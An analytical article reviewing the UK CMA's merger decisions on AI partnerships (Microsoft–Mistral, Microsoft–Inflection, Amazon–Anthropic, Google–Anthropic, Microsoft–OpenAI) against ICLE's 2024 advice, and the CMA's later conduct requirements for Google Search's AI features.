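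While this evidence is missing, much depends on who has to prove their case. An August 2024 post on Truth on the Market accepts that AI markets could have competition problems, but argues that authorities need "more than hypothetical risks" before they take enforcement action. By contrast, *Antitrust & AI supply chains* argues that it is much easier to keep a market open to challengers than to reopen it later. It makes sense to ask for stronger evidence when a mistake would be harder to undo. An authority can close a review that finds nothing, but it may not be able to revive a start-up that ran out of money after a blocked deal, or to separate two companies that have spent years combining their staff and technology.

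## What did the authority do next, and did it fit ICLE's advice?

The CMA looked into five deals, including all three that ICLE had written about, and blocked none of them. Manne and colleagues had argued for much the same result. But in four cases the CMA decided only that it could not review the deal as a merger, without ruling on whether the deal hurt competition. In the fifth, it read merger law more broadly than ICLE had, then found no significant harm. By 2026 it was using different powers to deal with some of Google's AI products, and ICLE objected to that too.

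### The deals ICLE described

Manne and colleagues took the terms of the deals from press reports. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which was then worth $18.4 billion. That would be about 22% of the company if all the money had bought shares at that price. Amazon would reportedly get no board seat or special voting rights, so Manne and colleagues saw little reason to think it had gained "indirect or de facto control".

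Microsoft was reportedly investing $16 million in Mistral, a company worth $2.1 billion, for a stake of less than 1%. Manne and colleagues were confident that the deal would not affect competition.

The third deal involved Inflection, which developed the chatbot Pi. Microsoft had hired two of its three founders and paid $620 million for a non-exclusive right to sell access to Inflection's model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Manne and colleagues wrote that the hiring "currently does not fall under the scope of merger laws". They acknowledged that the licence might give Microsoft some limited control over Inflection's strategy, but saw no evidence that it would. They also said all three deals involved minority stakes, although they mentioned no stake in Inflection.

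### When does a deal count as a merger?

The CMA can review a deal only if it creates what UK law calls a relevant merger situation. In 2024 a completed deal had to meet three conditions:

- Two businesses stop being distinct, because one gains enough control over the other.
- The target has UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal adds to that share.
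- The CMA acts in time, normally within four months of the deal or of the main facts becoming known.

The CMA must first decide whether a deal meets these conditions, and only then whether it might substantially reduce competition, so a deal that doesn't meet them can still do harm.

A company can gain enough control without buying a majority of the shares. The lowest level that counts is material influence, the ability to affect the other company's commercial strategy. It can come from votes, board seats, contracts or the other company's dependence on its investor for money. The CMA had applied the idea to stakes as low as Amazon's 16% of the delivery company Deliveroo, according to *Competition law at a technological inflection point*, a review of these cases by the law firm Macfarlanes.

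So the size of Amazon's stake in Anthropic could not settle the matter. The absence of de facto control could not settle it either, because material influence is a lower threshold. Manne and colleagues also mentioned more relevant facts, such as the lack of board seats or exclusivity.

### What the CMA decided

| Deal | Decision | Ground | Did the CMA rule on harm to competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
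| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No material influence | No |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | A merger, which the CMA cleared | Yes |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | UK turnover and share of supply too small | No |
| Alphabet (Google) and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | No |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No increase in control since 2019 | No |

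The CMA decided the Mistral case eight days after ICLE filed. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that would turn into shares if Mistral raised more money. Microsoft would then own less than 1% of Mistral, and it had no board seat or veto. Up to this point, the CMA's reasoning was close to ICLE's.

The CMA also examined computing power, which the filing had largely ignored. Mistral had agreed to use Microsoft's Azure and to offer its main commercial models there. The CMA said that contracts like these could give a cloud company material influence over a developer if they made the developer dependent on it, for example by tying the developer to one supplier. Mistral was not in that position, because Microsoft provided a fairly modest part of its contracted computing power and customers could also get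 its models through Amazon, the data company Snowflake and Mistral itself.

Some technology companies disliked this reasoning even though the CMA had decided not to investigate the deal. Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, called the grounds for suspecting influence "threadbare at best" and the dependency test too vague and broad. This is a reasonable complaint about legal certainty, which Manne and colleagues had also wanted for start-ups. Developers could learn from the decision that a small, non-exclusive contract was safe, but not how much dependence would be too much.

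On **Inflection**, the CMA disagreed with ICLE about the law. It found that Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team, not just two founders. The CMA explained in its summary, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, that a business for this purpose is a set of activities, not a legal entity. A group of employees and their know-how can count as a business if they allow the activity to continue under a new owner. The CMA's guidance already covered this when ICLE filed.

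Microsoft had also gained access to Inflection's intellectual property, and the team could continue with its earlier plans for consumer products. The CMA therefore concluded that Microsoft had taken over Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. It added that hiring a team with the right know-how might count as a merger even if no other assets were acquired.

The deal also had to meet the 25% test. The CMA measured shares by visits to chatbot websites in the UK in February 2024. It counted ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's products because it believed Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. On that basis, Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of visits, and Inflection's share was between 0% and 5%.

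The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Pi was about as capable as many other chatbots and stood out for its focus on emotional intelligence, but it had few users and had not gained many more. Competitors did not see its special features as a serious threat and could copy them if customers wanted them. Inflection had only begun to build a service for businesses, and none of the potential customers who had looked at it found anything that made it more attractive than established alternatives.

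Manne and colleagues were right that this deal was unlikely to hurt competition, but wrong to treat the hiring as outside merger law. This matters for later deals because if Microsoft hired a leading developer's staff in the same way, the CMA could claim the power to review the deal and might well object to it.

Amazon invested in Anthropic through two loans, $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, which could convert into non-voting shares. That supports ICLE's point about voting control. But according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon was also Anthropic's main cloud provider and had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Manne and colleagues did not mention that right, which Amazon had disclosed to the CMA in April.

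The CMA said such rights and contracts could in principle contribute to material influence, but it did not decide whether they had done so here. It did not need to, because Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year was below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies supplied 25%.

CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, had predicted the second part of this in its own response to the CMA. It argued that the companies overlapped only in developing foundation models, and that a 25% share was implausible when the CMA had identified over 300 competitors. The CMA had counted models, not companies, but CCIA was right about the result. ICLE therefore got the outcome it preferred, but for a reason that had little to do with its main argument. That reason may not apply to later deals, since a fast-growing developer may have much higher UK sales by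 the time of its next one.

The CMA's reasoning on Google's partnership with Anthropic gives ICLE more support, although the filing had not covered this deal. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA described Google as an investor with non-voting shares and no board seat, and as a major supplier of computing power. Google also had consultation rights under a private letter that the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon.

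The CMA read many of the companies' internal documents to see how the relationship worked in practice. Google and Anthropic were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic seemed to have arranged its contracts to avoid depending on a single supplier, with Amazon as its main cloud provider, several ways to sell its models and a range of investors. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

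This is better evidence for ICLE's view of minority stakes than anything in the filing, because the CMA checked behaviour as well as contract terms. But it also shows why an authority might want to look into such deals. Manne and colleagues had said that public information suggested the three deals they discussed might not need a merger investigation. In this case, the public information left out rights that the CMA considered relevant.

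### The deal the CMA was too late to review

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the largest of the five and took the longest to assess. The CMA first asked for comments in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. The CMA thought Microsoft might have helped secure his return, which could mean Microsoft had gained more control over OpenAI.

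In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, its supply of computing power and its rights to OpenAI's technology. By the time of the decision, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion but had no right to appoint a director. The agreements of 2019 and 2021 had given it the right to appoint one to the board of OpenAI's parent charity, but it never did so. The CMA nevertheless believed that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft acknowledged this during the investigation.

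An investor can therefore have material influence without a board seat. This is consistent with ICLE's argument about the other deals, which rested partly on their lack of exclusivity. Microsoft, by contrast, had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had an exclusive licence to most of its technology.

In 2025 the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI had become de facto control. It found no clear line between the two, but decided that Microsoft did not have control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on it for computing power. In January 2025 Microsoft had announced that it would give up part of its exclusivity. It kept the first right to supply new capacity, but OpenAI could now also build data centres with other partners through the Stargate project, which had an initial investment of $100 billion. It is unclear whether the CMA's investigation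 encouraged Microsoft to loosen the terms.

The CMA could no longer review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019, because the time limit had passed. It had seen no reason to investigate then, since AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft told the CMA about its new agreement with OpenAI in February 2023, the CMA again did not investigate, because Microsoft probably already had material influence and the new terms did not change that.

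As a result, the CMA never determined in its merger review whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the most important in the industry, had reduced competition. It said its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". It had worried that Microsoft might restrict competitors' access to OpenAI's models, for example in cloud services and office software, but it did not have to decide whether this was likely.

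Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the clearest example in the five cases of what can go wrong when an authority waits. The CMA lost its chance to apply merger law to Microsoft's original influence before anyone could tell how much that influence would matter. The case does not show that the partnership did harm, or that a review in 2019 would have predicted ChatGPT.

The civil society groups that wanted the CMA to go further had asked it, in a submission that ARTICLE 19 published, to consider whether the three partnerships in its call for views were anti-competitive agreements under the Competition Act 1998. An agreement can be anti-competitive under that law without one company controlling another, so the merger decisions did not resolve that question.

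### A new emphasis on growth

The CMA's review of foundation models had no further formal stage after the technical update of April 2024. The CMA later wrote on the review's web page that it continued to monitor AI markets, with a focus on "consumers, competition, investment, productivity and growth", and might publish updates from time to time. The mention of investment and productivity is closer to the case ICLE made in 2024.

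This was also the government's policy. In comments on a government consultation in 2026, ICLE noted that the business secretary had removed Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the CMA in January 2025 and replaced him with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK. In May 2025 the government told the CMA to prioritise action that would help growth and investment, and to consider whether authorities in other countries could deal with a problem instead. ICLE reported that the CMA had opened no in-depth merger investigations in the year before the consultation.

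This pressure does not seem to explain the AI merger decisions. The CMA had made four of the five before Bokkerink left, and it had decided the Mistral case before the 2024 election. There is also no sign that ICLE's filing changed the results. The CMA did not cite it in the Mistral decision or the Amazon and Anthropic decision.

### Google's search engine and AI answers

In its April 2024 update paper, the CMA had also worried that incumbents would use their existing products to favour their own AI services. It could address this concern even if there was no merger to review. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can give a very large technology company strategic market status in a particular activity and then set rules for the company's conduct, called conduct requirements.

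In July 2025 the CMA proposed strategic market status for Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. Manne, Auer and Zúñiga (2025), in *CMA’s Proposal to Designate Apple and Google with Strategic Market Status*, replied that the two companies competed hard, most recently in AI. They warned that broad rules, such as requirements to work with other companies' products, could delay AI features on phones. Large investments by both companies are evidence that they compete with each other, but not that an independent AI developer can reach phone users on equal terms, which was closer to the CMA's concern in 2024.

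The CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search on 10 October 2025. In January 2026 it proposed three conduct requirements, and ICLE responded the next month. One requirement would make Google regularly ask people which search engine they wanted, another would make it rank results fairly, and the third dealt directly with AI.

It concerned what Google does with material from publishers' websites. Google copies web pages to build its search index, and it can also use them for AI Overviews (written summaries in its search results), AI Mode and its Gemini assistant. The CMA argued that publishers had "no realistic option" but to let Google copy their pages, because they needed to appear in search. That let Google get material for its AI services as well.

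Under the proposal, publishers could stay in ordinary search while refusing to let Google use their pages to write AI answers or train its broader AI services. Google would also have to explain how it used their material, give them figures on how people engaged with it and take reasonable steps to credit them. The CMA provisionally decided not to let publishers refuse the use of their pages to fine-tune Google's search models, after Google said such refusals could make its ordinary rankings worse.

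In *CMA Google Search Conduct Requirements*, Auer and Oliveira Neto (2026) supported disclosure and credit but opposed much of the rest. They argued that whether an AI company may use published material is a matter for copyright law, which applies to everyone. The proposed rule would bind Google, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could keep using the same web pages. If many publishers refused, Google's answers would have gaps and its users would be worse off.

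The last point is a real drawback, and the CMA would have to weigh it against the benefit to publishers. The complaint about unequal treatment is less convincing. A publisher can try to keep OpenAI's software off its website without disappearing from Google's results, but it cannot refuse Google so easily. That difference was the CMA's reason for a rule that applied only to Google.

Auer and Oliveira Neto also repeated ICLE's argument from 2024 that having enough data matters more than having the most. They pointed out that the developers of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek had built leading models without a dominant search index. Yet they also argued that Google's answers would get noticeably worse if it lost publishers' pages. Both can be true, because a model can learn general knowledge from old text but needs recent pages to answer questions about today's news. But if so, the 2024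 argument, which was mainly about building models, applies much less to AI search, where a current index of the web may be a lasting advantage.

They also explained more fully than in the 2024 filing why they think false positives do more damage than false negatives. Following the American judge Frank Easterbrook, they argued that high profits attract new competitors, which partly corrects a mistaken failure to act, whereas a mistaken ban can end a promising line of innovation. Their example was Google displacing AOL. But in the same submission they show that Google's share of searches in Europe stayed between roughly 90% and 95% from 2015 to 2025. They use this to argue that asking people to choose a search engine changes little, but it also means that no new competitor took much of the market from Google in that time. Chatbots may be starting to do so now, though a chart of search engines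 would not show it.
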